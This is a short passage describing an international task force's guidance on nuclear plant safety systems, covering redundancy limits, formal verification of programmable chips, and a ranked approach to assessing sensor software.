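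The international task force likewise requires diversity and separation in a plant's safety systems, but it forbids protective mechanisms that add unnecessary complexity, noting that the failure of such a mechanism can itself endanger the plant. For programmable logic chips, it lists formal verification as one of several suitable techniques, along with simulation and timing analysis.

The task force does not always prefer more layers. For a sensor with built-in software that may fail on no more than one demand in 100, its first choice is to obtain and analyse the source code. If the manufacturer won't provide the code, the next choice is statistical testing. The last choice is to use several different sensors whose code nobody has seen.
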